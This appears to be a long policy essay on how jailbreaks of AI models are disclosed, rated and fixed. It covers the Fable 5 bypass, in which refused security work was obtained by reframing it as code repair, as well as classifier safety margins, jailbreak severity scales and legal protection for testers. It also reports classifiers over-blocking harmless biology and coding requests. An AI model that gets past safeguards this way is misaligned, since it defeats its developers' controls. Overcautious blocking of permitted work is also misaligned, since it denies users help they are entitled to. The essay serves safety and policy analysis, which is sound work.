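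Fixing a weakness in a guardrail's design takes longer than blocking a prompt. Anthropic's classifiers of early 2025 judged questions and answers separately, and testers learned to exploit this. A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* described a replacement that reads each answer together with its question. Testers found 13 serious flaws in 695,000 attempts on the old design and 2 in 226,000 on the new one, so the rate fell by about half. The company then reduced the computation the system needed and changed it further, and in 1,700 hours of testing nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final version. Experts outside the bounty programme broke an intermediate version, using automated tools and considerable effort.

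### What a fix costs other users

A developer can block almost any jailbreak quickly by refusing more requests, so a fix should be judged by how many harmless requests it blocks as well as by its speed. The prototype that Anthropic tested for *Constitutional Classifiers* refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's website. The company cut this to 0.38% in the next version and to 0.05%, or 500 exchanges in every million, with the design of January 2026.

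Those systems covered only CBRN weapons. Fable 5's classifiers cover more subjects and are deliberately cautious. Anthropic's early figure, reported by Tech Jacks Solutions, is that the classifiers sent fewer than 5% of sessions to an older model. Nobody outside Anthropic has checked this figure, and it isn't comparable with the 0.05% figure because one session can contain many exchanges.

An average also doesn't show which users are most affected. According to Silicon Canals, journalists at The Verge and Business Insider found that the biology classifier diverted questions about mRNA vaccines, the basic mechanisms of cancer, and even "What are mitochondria". A researcher at the Institute for Disease Modeling reported that it reacted to sessions where the only typed message was "Hello". Anthropic later spent several weeks rewriting the classifier's rules with expert advice, and retrained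 it to let more harmless biology through.

A developer under public pressure may release a broad block quickly rather than take longer to build a precise one. An Anthropic spokesperson acknowledged in Fortune (2026) that users might see more false alarms as the company adjusted its classifiers to new threats. If publication speeds up a fix mainly by making it cruder, the fix will also block more legitimate requests from biologists and programmers.

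### How much a jailbroken model helps

The best experiment on uplift in biology took place in a laboratory near Boston between June and August 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Over eight weeks, the participants worked alone with a harmless laboratory virus on five tasks that resemble the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff assessing the results didn't know who had used AI.

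Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed the three central tasks, which was the main measure. AI users did somewhat better at growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded against 55.3%, and they succeeded about six days sooner. They also got further at 21 of the 22 tracked steps. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

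The models ran without safety classifiers, so participants had roughly the access that a very good jailbreak would have given them. The participants were also novices, who are less likely than experts to find a jailbreak themselves and so more likely to need a published one. The trial therefore suggests that publishing a biology jailbreak in mid-2025 would have given novices at most a modest advantage.

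The trial can't establish much more than that. Experts had forecast success rates of 12% without AI and 27% with it, but the actual rates were so low that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The laboratory supplied the equipment and materials, so the trial didn't test whether AI helps people obtain them. Hong and colleagues warn against using the result as an estimate of "worst-case frontier risk". The models tested are also more than a year old. Current models score higher on tests of biological knowledge, though the trial showed that good scores on such tests don't guarantee success in the laboratory.

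Jailbreaks may make a model less useful. *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) measured this using questions with checkable answers, such as maths problems, and found that some jailbreaks reduced a model's usefulness by up to 91%. Anthropic's researchers saw a similar effect when they tested Claude Opus 4 on difficult science questions. It answered 74% correctly in normal use, but 49% under one jailbreak and 32% under another.

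That protection may be disappearing. *The Jailbreak Tax* did not find a smaller loss in the more capable models of its time, but Timm and colleagues cite *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) as evidence that the loss vanishes as models improve. The loss also varies between jailbreaks. If people share and copy whichever prompt gives the best answers, the average is a poor guide to the loss from the prompts attackers will actually use.

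The biology trial is also a poor guide to cyberattacks. A novice in a laboratory can contaminate the cells even with perfect instructions, but a novice with a jailbroken coding model can run the program at once, paste in the error message and ask for a correction. The criminal who sold AI-written ransomware, for example, had only basic coding skills. Publishing a cyber jailbreak could therefore help amateurs more than publishing a biology one, even though the worst biological attack would be far deadlier.

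### The data that would settle the question

Developers could supply A and B from their own records. They know when each report arrived, whether the method was already public and when they switched on a fix. If the clearinghouse that Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose also recorded which jailbreaks had been public from the start, outsiders could compare public posting with private reporting. The comparison would be rough, because jailbreaks that people post may be easier to fix, or more embarrassing, than those they report privately.

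Researchers could make a fairer comparison by testing harmless jailbreaks, such as prompts that make a model write rude poems. They would toss a coin to decide whether to post each one or report it privately, then time the fix. Companies would presumably work harder to fix a prompt that gets a model to explain how to make a nerve agent, so the times wouldn't apply to dangerous jailbreaks. The experiment would still show whether publicity speeds up fixes at all.

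Duplicate reports would help to estimate p. Suppose two teams work separately on the same model and find 20 and 30 jailbreaks, including 6 that both teams found. The second team has found 30% of the first team's jailbreaks, which is a rough estimate of how often another skilled searcher has a given method. The overlap also suggests that the model has about 100 jailbreaks in total (20 × 30 ÷ 6), or more if both teams found the easiest ones first. Bounty programmes already receive duplicates, but they would have to agree on when two prompts count as the same jailbreak, which is the problem Google raised.

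A developer that stores conversations could measure more directly how a jailbreak spreads. When a new jailbreak appears on X, the developer could search the previous 30 days of conversations for earlier use, then count how many additional accounts try the method each day until it fixes the problem. Most of those accounts would belong to curious people, so the developer would have to count requests for dangerous help separately from requests for jokes.

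To measure uplift, somebody would have to repeat the biology trial with current models and add a third group that uses a model with its guardrails on. The difference between that group and the one with unguarded models would show how much a jailbreak adds. If success were as rare as it was in 2025, the trial would need about 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the success rate from 6.6% to 13.2%. The three groups would total nearly 1,000 novices, each needing about eight weeks in a laboratory.

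## How severe a jailbreak is, and who decides

In June 2026, the US government had to judge within days how dangerous a bypass of Fable 5 was, and nobody had measurements of this kind. Anthropic considered the bypass minor, but the government imposed restrictions that took the model off the market for almost three weeks. In July, the government let OpenAI launch a model in which British government testers had found much broader jailbreaks.

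### From release to return

Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June, are the same underlying model with different guardrails. Fable 5 refused some security work, but researchers at Amazon found that it would do the same work if they presented it as an ordinary request to repair code. *‘Fix this code’* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the Trump administration learned of this partly through a phone call between Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, and the White House. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, adds that researchers at several other companies had also jailbroken the model, but doesn't name them.

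On Friday 12 June, the Commerce Department imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model, inside or outside the United States. The controls would have covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. According to CNAS, the government had never used these powers to restrict an AI model.

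Over the next two weeks, Anthropic reviewed the evidence with the government and Amazon and trained a new classifier. The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 became available again on 1 July.

### What the Amazon researchers had found

Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, gives the fullest public account of the research in her company's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. Anthropic had privately sent her the paper. She explains that the researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review this code for security problems but agreed to repair it. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts for testing the repairs.

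Anthropic's description of the result is slightly more alarming. It says that the model identified a number of vulnerabilities and in one case wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit one. The two accounts may describe the same thing, because programmers often check a repair by writing a test that attempts the attack and confirms that it now fails. The attack in that test may succeed against an unrepaired copy of the software.

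Moussouris denies that this was a guardrail bypass. Defenders find flaws, fix them and test the fixes every day, and she considers help with this work the most valuable thing a model can offer them. Kahn gives the opposing argument that the model has to find a flaw before it can fix it, so an attacker could use the same request to find flaws in other people's software. If a jailbreak is any prompt that gets past a guardrail, the researchers had found one, because the model did a task it had refused when they described it differently. But the model may have been wrong to refuse the first time.

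The choice of code also limits what the research can show. A model may recognise a publicly known flaw from its training, and a planted flaw may be easier to spot than one that experienced programmers have overlooked for years. The researchers showed that the guardrail was inconsistent but, at least in Moussouris's account, not that the same request would uncover a serious flaw nobody knew about, which is what a government would most need to know.

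### Whether weaker models could do the same

Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 were among those that found the same vulnerabilities. All eight models Anthropic tested, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its less capable models, could write the same demonstration of an exploit. Anthropic concluded that the bypass had exposed no ability unique to Mythos.

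Many security professionals agreed. Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer at Facebook, organised an open letter against the controls, and about 100 of them had signed it by 15 June. The signatories accepted that Mythos-class models were good at finding flaws and writing exploits, but said the models were not "uniquely good at these tasks".

Comparing Fable 5 with weaker models is the right way to measure uplift, because a criminal who can get the same help from Haiku gains nothing by jailbreaking Fable 5. But Anthropic compared the models only on the tasks in Amazon's report. If those tasks were easy, the result is little guide to what Fable 5 might do with harder ones. Anthropic's post describes no attempt to use the bypass on harder code. A better test would have been to give Fable 5 code that the weaker models had failed on, phrase the request as a repair, and see whether it found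 anything they had missed.

### The administration's reasons

The administration said the report came from a "highly credible trusted partner", according to CNAS. The administration acted after Anthropic didn't immediately fix the bypass and disable access. Anthropic complained that it had received only "verbal evidence". That is hard to reconcile with the paper it sent to Moussouris, unless Anthropic received the paper separately from the government's warning or after it.

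There is a reasonable case for acting quickly. Fable 5's guardrails keep its users from the abilities of Mythos 5, which Anthropic says can find and exploit software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. An official who hears, three days after launch, that a simple request gets past those guardrails can't yet know how severe the jailbreak is. Suspending the model for a few days would disrupt some of its users' work, but a hospital might lose its records if the model stays available. On this view, a credible warning that the jailbreak might be severe is enough to justify a suspension.

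This reasoning justifies a short pause better than a long one, because each day gives the government more time to test the bypass. It is also a weak argument for using export controls. If Anthropic had been able to check passports, an American criminal could have kept using the model while a Canadian hospital's security team lost access. CyberScoop reports that Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration at the Commerce Department under George W. Bush, welcomed the lifting of the controls but saw "the risks of ad hoc, transactional policymaking" in the affair.

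Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The government doesn't seem to have published its own assessment of how severe the bypass was.

### Who had read the report

Most people who argued publicly about the bypass had not read the research, and several of those who had read it stood to gain or lose from the outcome.

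| Party | Had read the report? | Interest |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Wrote it | Sells access to Claude through its cloud service, but is also an AI developer |
| Administration | Had a copy, according to Moussouris | Responsible for national security, and already on tense terms with Anthropic |
| Anthropic | Yes | Couldn't sell its best public model until the controls ended |
| Moussouris | Yes | Says Anthropic didn't pay her, but has long opposed broad export controls on security work |
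| Signers of the open letter | No, apart from Moussouris | Many use such models in their work |

Moussouris believed in mid-June that she was the only outside expert who had read the paper. She is well qualified to judge it because she co-wrote the international standards for handling vulnerabilities, and she sits on an advisory committee of the department that issued the order. She also had firm views on export controls before she read it. In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement between countries on exports of weapons and dual-use technology, added controls on "intrusion software" that were worded so broadly they covered people reporting flaws to one another. Moussouris was in the American expert group that spent years negotiating exemptions. Anthropic could have predicted her opinion of another export control, which is a reason to want a reviewer the company didn't choose.

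The administration may not have been neutral either. Kahn cites an Axios report in which an unnamed source said that the administration saw Moussouris as a "radical Democrat", and that Anthropic's decision to consult her might have contributed to the controls. If this single anonymous account is accurate, officials were weighing more than the severity of the jailbreak.

It also remains unclear why Amazon tested Fable 5 and when it first told Anthropic. A plot against a competitor seems unlikely, because Amazon sold Fable 5 through its cloud service, so it had good reason to test it and presumably lost sales when it became unavailable. The dates would show whether Anthropic had a fair chance to respond before the White House heard.

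### How the safety margin works

Anthropic's defence of Fable 5 also relied on the safety margin, the harmless requests that its classifiers block on purpose. A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this margin makes jailbreaks less dangerous.

Suppose a classifier gives each request a score from 0 to 100 for how dangerous it looks, and the requests that could do real harm score 60 or more. A developer with no safety margin blocks only requests that score 60 or more. Someone then finds a wording that lowers any request's score by 15 points. A dangerous request that would have scored 70 now scores 55 and gets through.

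If the developer blocks everything from 40 up, the same request still fails, because 55 is above 40. The trick now works only on requests that would have scored between 40 and 54, which are harmless. To get any dangerous request through, a jailbreaker would need a wording that lowers the score by more than 20 points. But the model also turns away honest users whose requests score between 40 and 59.

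Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. In the month before launch, it doubled the number of people working on these safeguards by moving staff from other teams. Anthropic admitted at launch that the safeguards were "still stricter than would be ideal". According to the company, every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by the end of June, including the repair request, had reached only minor material, such as material in the margin.

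The example assumes that the developer knows where real danger begins. In practice, the developer also decides where to draw that line, and can call a jailbreak minor by judging that whatever got through was harmless. The developer may well be right, but its claim that a jailbreak "only" reached the safety margin is a judgement about danger and should be checked like any other.

### The 99% fix and its cost

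Anthropic says that the new classifier blocks the repair request in over 99% of cases, and that when the request gets through, the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. If 1% of tries got past the classifier, someone would have an even chance of getting through at least once in about 69 independent tries. The 99% figure applies to one technique, so it doesn't measure how well the model resists others.

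The 99% figure comes from Anthropic. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the Commerce Department that tests AI models, examined the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, found both "extraordinarily strong". Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* states that CAISI verified the 99%, but Anthropic didn't claim that in its announcement.

Anthropic did not say how many more harmless coding and debugging requests the classifier flags and hands to Opus 4.8. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris argues that routine coding and debugging is the daily work of defence, and that most organisations that need help will never qualify for Mythos. She adds that other American developers now feel pressure to over-block to avoid similar treatment.

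She had predicted in June that the behaviour couldn't meaningfully be fixed and that any attempt would weaken the model for defenders. Anthropic did block the technique, so the first prediction was too strong unless "meaningfully" means "without harming defenders". Anthropic admitted that the fix did weaken the model for defenders. How much they lost is unknown, since some of them could do the same work with Opus 4.8. She and Anthropic both say that other models find the same flaws. If so, defenders who have to use those models for such tasks lose less than her sporting metaphors suggest, which weakens her case a little.

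Her broader claim that restricting these models does nothing to slow attackers is also too strong. She expected many foreign and downloadable models to match Fable and Mythos "within months", which implies that attackers without access would be behind until then. Defenders could use those months to fix flaws if they have the better model.

Anthropic has since loosened its restrictions. *Made with Fable 5.1* announces that Fable 5's successor, released in September 2026, is allowed to find software vulnerabilities but not to write exploits for them. The company reports 60% fewer false alarms in cybersecurity, and some of that drop comes from allowing more requests rather than from a more accurate classifier. Customers could now simply ask for much of what Amazon's researchers had obtained through a bypass in June. Anthropic made a similar change for biology in August, which in its tests cut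 handoffs from Fable 5 to a weaker model by about 85%.

### GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June to a small group of partners vetted by the government, and says it limited the release at the government's request. The White House approved a wider release on 8 July, and OpenAI launched the model publicly the next day.

Before GPT-5.6 launched, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found universal jailbreaks, some of which kept working through long tasks that the model carried out by itself, including finding flaws and developing exploits. The government didn't suspend GPT-5.6, although *Policy Pulse*, citing Fortune's comparison with Fable 5, calls AISI's finding arguably worse. That seems right, because Amazon's researchers had to turn Fable 5's output into scripts by hand, whereas a jailbroken GPT-5.6 could do much of an attacker's work.

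There are possible justifications. AISI had privileged access that an ordinary attacker lacks, and OpenAI may have blocked the jailbreaks before launch. FAR.AI's cheaper attacks later failed against GPT-5.6, as they did against Fable 5. The government had already held GPT-5.6 back for almost two weeks, so it was less likely to be surprised. If Mythos is better at hacking, as Anthropic claims, a flaw in Fable 5's guardrails could also give attackers access to more dangerous capabilities.

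But AISI had jailbroken Fable 5 before its release as well. According to Anthropic's safety documentation, cited by CNAS, AISI needed hours to develop a jailbreak that worked in a single exchange and days to extend it to longer tasks. In April, AISI had taken six hours to find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5. Expert testers could therefore jailbreak all three models, but the US government restricted only the one that a large company had phoned the White House about. Three cases can't prove that the phone call mattered more than the severity of the jailbreak, but they make it hard to identify a rule behind the government's decisions.

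### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

If skilled testers can jailbreak every leading model, officials need to know how severe a jailbreak is, not just that it exists. Soon after Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale. It was developing the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other members of Project Glasswing, the programme that gives trusted partners access to Mythos.

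A grader scores each jailbreak on four axes.

| Axis | High score | Low score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Produces expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts | Adds nothing to the tools attackers already have |
| Breadth | Works on many targets and kinds of attack | Works on a single vulnerability |
| Ease of weaponization | Works almost at once, with little skill | Takes skilled prompting and many retries |
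| Discoverability | Already public or very easy to find | Takes months of specialist work, or a trusted finder keeps it secret |

Capability gain is about knowledge of hacking, and ease of weaponization is about skill with AI models. A jailbreak might therefore be very hard to use but still help an experienced hacker a great deal, or be very easy to use but help them little.

The grader adds the four scores and converts the total into one of five levels: none (CJS-0), low (CJS-1), medium (CJS-2), high (CJS-3) or critical (CJS-4). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. According to Mitchell (2026) in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, a public prompt that switches off a model's safety behaviour for many kinds of attack rates CJS-4, while a textbook demonstration of a common attack on databases rates CJS-0.

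If capability gain is zero, the grader stops and rates the jailbreak CJS-0, however broad, easy or well known it is. Otherwise, the grader may raise the calculated level but not lower it. Reasons to raise it include that no repair is likely soon, that the jailbreak becomes more dangerous in combination with another, or that it has revealed a serious and previously unknown flaw in widely used software. The rule stops a company from lowering an embarrassing result after calculating it, although the company can still be lenient when it gives the four scores.

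### Log4Shell in 2021 and today

Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a real flaw in Log4j, software that a huge number of programs use to record their activity. The flaw became public in December 2021 and let attackers run their own code on other people's machines.

If someone had jailbroken a model in December 2021 and used it to find Log4Shell before any other tool could, capability gain would be high, because an attacker would have had a way into a huge number of systems that nobody knew to protect. Breadth would depend on what else the jailbreak could do, and would be zero if it found only this one flaw. The other two scores would depend on how much prompting the jailbreak took and how many people knew about it. Even if low breadth held the total down, the grader could raise the severity level, because Anthropic lists a hidden flaw in such widely used software as a reason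 to do so.

Now suppose someone uses a jailbreak to get a current model to find the same flaw. Every scanner already detects it, so capability gain is zero and the jailbreak rates CJS-0. The model has done the same thing in both cases, but the rating has changed because attackers can now get the answer elsewhere.

The repair request that brought down Fable 5 would probably rate CJS-0 too, if Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is correct. But the rule about zero makes the rating very sensitive to that comparison. Suppose every axis runs from 0 to 4. The request took little skill with AI, newspapers had described it, and it worked on several flaws, so a grader might give it 4, 4 and 3 on the other axes. A capability gain of 0 would then make it merely informational, while a gain of 1 would bring its total to 12 out of 16, and nobody may lower the resulting level.

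A much more powerful jailbreak could score lower. One that gives expert-level help (4) with several kinds of attack (3), but takes some skill (2) and is known only to a trusted finder (0), totals 9. The lower ranking may be correct while the finder keeps the method secret, but if the method leaks, discoverability rises to 4 and the total to 13. A published rating should therefore include its date and all four scores, because the level alone doesn't show that a single leak could change it.

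If the scale had existed in June, Anthropic and the government could still have disagreed about capability gain, but they would have known that they disagreed only about this one score, and which experiment would settle it.

### A baseline that moves

Rating a jailbreak by how much it adds to what attackers can already get from existing tools is a sensible way to decide how urgently to fix it, but it can hide a growing danger. Each time a developer releases a model with weak guardrails, jailbreaks of better-guarded models add less, so their ratings fall. All the ratings could fall to zero while attackers become steadily more capable.

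Two companies could also point to each other's jailbroken models to play down jailbreaks of their own. Anthropic could argue that a jailbreak that gets Fable 5 to write a certain exploit adds nothing if a jailbroken GPT-5.6 can write it too, and OpenAI could argue the reverse. Anthropic's draft compares a jailbreak with what "widely available" tools can do, so the result depends heavily on whether those tools include jailbroken models. Counting only what a model gives an ordinary user would stop the companies from excusing each other, but it would ignore FAR.AI's finding that an attacker can break the guardrails of some leading models for less than $300. A grader could report both what the jailbreak adds to tools that answer freely and what it adds to models that someone would first have to jailbreak.

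The rating also omits where the model is running. Resilient Cyber says the same jailbreak is a much bigger problem in an AI agent that controls a company's servers than in a customer-service chatbot. It compares the CJS scale with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which has rated software flaws from 0 to 10 for nearly two decades. CVSS gave people a shared way to describe severity, but many organisations decided what to repair first using only the score, which doesn't reflect whether anyone is exploiting the flaw. According to Resilient Cyber, CISA now sets federal repair deadlines using a broader decision method instead of CVSS scores.

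The CJS axes also don't record whether criminals are already using the jailbreak. Anthropic seems to think this matters, though. It promised to start deploying defences immediately in the most severe cases, and its example was a jailbreak that someone was actively using to devastate power grids or banks.

### Who should do the grading

The draft doesn't stop a developer from grading jailbreaks of its own model. A CJS-0 rating would have helped Anthropic greatly in June, and Anthropic itself ran the comparison that would have justified one. Outsiders can use most of the models it tested, but they can't repeat the comparison without the code from Amazon's report. Publishing that code probably wouldn't have helped attackers much, since its flaws were either already public or invented for the purpose.

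Discoverability creates a subtler conflict. A jailbreak scores lower if a trusted finder keeps it secret, so a company can improve its ratings by getting finders to sign NDAs. The lower score is fair because fewer people can use a secret jailbreak, but it gives the company a reason unrelated to safety to prefer secrecy.

Resilient Cyber proposes moving the work to an independent body, preferably the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that is developing a scoring system for AI vulnerabilities in general. The scoring project's founding members include the article's author and people from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, government agencies and universities, so the companies would still have a say but would share it with others.

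CNAS wants the government to decide how severe a jailbreak is. CAISI and the National Security Agency would receive reports, reproduce each jailbreak, test it on other companies' models, rate it and authorise what the public may learn. The rating would depend on how many subjects the jailbreak covers, how dangerous its results are, how many people could obtain it and whether it keeps working through a long conversation or a task the model performs alone. Anthropic's scale has no separate axis for the last criterion, which captures an important difference between Amazon's bypass and AISI's jailbreaks of GPT-5.6. The government would then match its response to the rating, from asking for a repair to cutting off public access.

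Government testers have no model to sell and could have compared Fable 5 with its rivals in June. But officials have political interests, and under this plan they would control what the public hears. Many jailbreakers would trust that arrangement even less than a company's NDA. Publishing the four ratings and the list of models tested would let outsiders notice if the government treated similar jailbreaks differently.

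The US government has made some of its criteria less public. An executive order of 2 June required several agencies to work out by 1 August how capable at hacking a model must be before special government oversight applies. *Policy Pulse* notes that the benchmarking process is classified. There are good reasons to keep the test questions secret, but a developer that can't see the threshold will find it hard to tell whether it is being treated like its competitors.

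### Later versions and other subjects

The Frontier Model Forum took up the idea and released version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework in November. According to Tom's Hardware, a grader scores four components from 0 to 3 and again compares a jailbreak with tools that people already have. A common scale should make it harder for a company to make excuses for its own model. But the Forum's members are AI developers, so the companies whose models are rated still write the rules. Version 1.0 also covers only guardrails against cyberattacks, according to Kumari's *Explained*.

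0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* covers more subjects. Its score runs from 0 to 10. The share of tested companies whose models are vulnerable counts for 25%, the share of models for 15%, the share of subjects on which the jailbreak works for 30%, and how dangerous the answers are for 30%. The formula is easy to check but can give odd results. A jailbreak that worked on every model and subject would score 7.0 even if its answers were worthless. One that worked on every subject and gave the most dangerous answers possible, but affected only one of five companies and three of 31 models, would score about 6.6. Rewarding breadth makes sense for a firm that sells scanning across many models, but a government worried about one very capable model would want the second jailbreak to score higher.

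Biology seems to have no equivalent of the CJS scale. The nearest thing is the category of "highly effective universal jailbreaks" in a 2025 safeguards document from Anthropic, which the company considers the most concerning. These jailbreaks get detailed, accurate and comprehensive answers to most questions in a subject. The category identifies the worst cases but doesn't help compare the rest, such as a jailbreak that gets excellent answers to only three questions.

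Adapting the CJS scale to biology would take more than changing the examples. A programmer can run an exploit and see within minutes whether it works, but checking a laboratory instruction may take weeks and may itself be dangerous. Graders would therefore have to rely more on expert opinion. Breadth may also matter less if a single answer supplies the one step an attacker was missing.

The rule that a jailbreak rates level 0 if it gives no capability gain is riskier for pathogens than for software. When Log4Shell became public, companies could install a patch, so an attacker who learns of it today finds fewer unprotected systems. Information about a dangerous pathogen can be public for decades without a comparable fix. If a grader wrongly assumes that attackers could easily have found and understood that information without the model, the mistake could do far more harm than it would for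 an old software flaw.

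## How to treat a report and the person who makes it

Someone who finds a jailbreak, even a minor one, has usually broken the developer's rules. OpenAI forbids ChatGPT users to "bypass any protective measures or safety mitigations", and its contract with business customers includes the same ban. But on its security page, OpenAI welcomes "the input of hackers acting in good faith". Someone who has just got past a guardrail therefore has to guess how the company will react.

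### What a finder risks

The most likely penalty is losing the account. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had each suspended public-interest researchers. The paper left out most of the details to protect the researchers' anonymity, but it described the case of Reid Southen, an artist and co-author who was studying plagiarism in images generated by Midjourney. Midjourney banned him, and when he opened two more accounts to finish the work, it banned those too without refunding his fees.

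Developers also ban people by mistake. On 23 October 2026, OpenAI closed the account of a security researcher who goes by log4j, citing "Cyber Abuse" but no particular activity, according to CafeF's *Chuyên gia bảo mật bị OpenAI khóa tài khoản "oan"* (2026). Two days earlier, log4j had posted about taking control of a Samsung television at home. The researcher claimed to have used OpenAI's service only to reverse-engineer software, and lost about $500 in credit. Eleven days after the ban, OpenAI restored the account and apologised for having "incorrectly deactivated" it, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *禁令解封！拆自家电视被封号，11天后OpenAI低头道歉，Anthropic不听* (2026). By log4j's account no jailbreak was involved, and the logs of someone who had been testing one would look much worse.

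A developer could also sue the finder for breach of contract, since the finder accepted terms that forbid bypasses. In the United States, it might sue under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which covers people who use a computer without authorisation or beyond what they have permission for. It might also sue under section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which prohibits getting around technical locks on copyrighted works.

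Prosecutors can sometimes bring charges under both laws. In 2022 the US Justice Department announced that it would not charge people under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for good-faith security research. But Ilona Cohen of HackerOne points out in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* that this policy doesn't necessarily cover all AI research. For example, a tester who gets a model to discriminate between job applicants may not have found a security flaw as the department defines it. Longpre and colleagues write that knowingly asking a model for certain material, especially images, can be a crime in some places whatever the reason.

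### The open letter of March 2024

In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter calling for "a safe harbor for independent AI ..." (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024, *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*). The paper by Longpre and colleagues from the same month contains draft wording for two promises that companies could make.

Under the legal safe harbor, a company promises not to sue anyone who tests its model in good faith and follows its disclosure policy. It treats the testing as authorised, waives the terms that would forbid it, and makes it known that the tester acted in good faith if someone else sues them. The technical safe harbor covers account bans. The company makes reasonable efforts not to penalise testers' accounts, hears appeals openly, and restores any account it closed over good-faith research. Neither promise protects testers from prosecution,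 because a company can't waive the criminal law.

Anthropic and Meta at that time reserved the right to decide whether a tester had acted in good faith, which would have let them withdraw protection from anyone whose findings they disliked. Longpre and colleagues wanted the tester's conduct judged afterwards, against published rules, so that the tester could defend it in court if necessary.

That works better for lawsuits than for accounts. By the time anyone reviews a bad-faith tester's conduct, the model has already answered the questions. Longpre and colleagues therefore also suggest that universities or non-profits vet testers in advance and give them access keys that the developer can trace. The organisation that vetted a tester would be responsible for any misuse. This is safer, but it leaves out self-taught hobbyists.

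The campaign had a small early success when OpenAI, after reading a draft of the paper, extended its safe harbor to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research", though the authors found the scope ambiguous. According to Klyman and colleagues, several other companies said they would change nothing until a government made them. Klyman and colleagues asked Congress to add AI research to a bill protecting people who study social media.

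### The copyright ruling of October 2024

The campaigners also tried the US Copyright Office, which considers exemptions from section 1201 every three years. Jonathan Weiss had petitioned for an exemption for research into bias in generative AI. HackerOne, the Hacking Policy Council and a group of academics wanted it to cover other harmful outputs as well. Trade groups opposed the exemption, including one that feared it would extend to DVD players containing AI.

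The Register of Copyrights, who heads the U.S. Copyright Office, recommended refusal, and the Librarian of Congress adopted her recommendations in full, according to the office's *Final Rule Published in Ninth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding* (2024). Her reasoning still favors jailbreakers, because she explains in the office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) that jailbreak prompts probably don't violate section 1201 in the first place.

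Section 1201 covers locks that open only with something like a password. A guardrail isn't such a lock, because an almost unlimited variety of prompts can get through it without a key. A jailbreak prompt goes through the same filters as every other prompt, and the filters fail to stop it. The Register thought that section 1201 also didn't cover opening a new account after a ban, since the tester logs in with a valid password, though she made clear that she wasn't endorsing the practice. An exemption might have done harm by implying that everyone it left out was breaking the law.

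The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a government agency that advises on these exemptions, disagreed on one point. It thought using a jailbreak to extract a model's hidden system prompt would count as circumvention. Pliny, a well-known jailbreaker, published what he said was Fable 5's system prompt, so he may have done what the two agencies disagree about.

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* says that a researcher threatened under section 1201 can now cite the Copyright Office's ruling in reply. But the Register based her opinion on a limited record, and a court might disagree. The ruling also doesn't change the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act.

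The Register mainly found that terms of service and bans were holding researchers back, and no copyright exemption could have changed those. One team left Baidu's chatbot Ernie out of its main jailbreak experiment partly because repeated failed attempts led to suspensions. The Register saw no sign that any platform had used section 1201 to deter this kind of research.

### HackerOne's safe harbor of January 2026

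On 20 January 2026, HackerOne (2026) announced its Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a standard text that companies using its platform can adopt. An adopter agrees to treat good-faith testing as authorised, not to sue, to exempt testers from some restrictive terms, and to support them if a third party makes a claim. HackerOne's *Safe Harbor* explicitly covers guardrail bypasses. A company shouldn't decide on its own that a tester acted in bad faith, and it can't withdraw the protection retroactively. Both conditions address complaints that Longpre and colleagues made two years earlier.

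The promise covers only systems that the adopter owns or controls, so someone whose prompt works on three companies' models is fully protected only if all three have adopted it. It also doesn't change what each company's reporting programme accepts, so a company could promise not to sue over jailbreaks and still refuse reports of them. HackerOne's summaries don't mention keeping testers' accounts open, although the exemption from restrictive terms might help a banned tester appeal.

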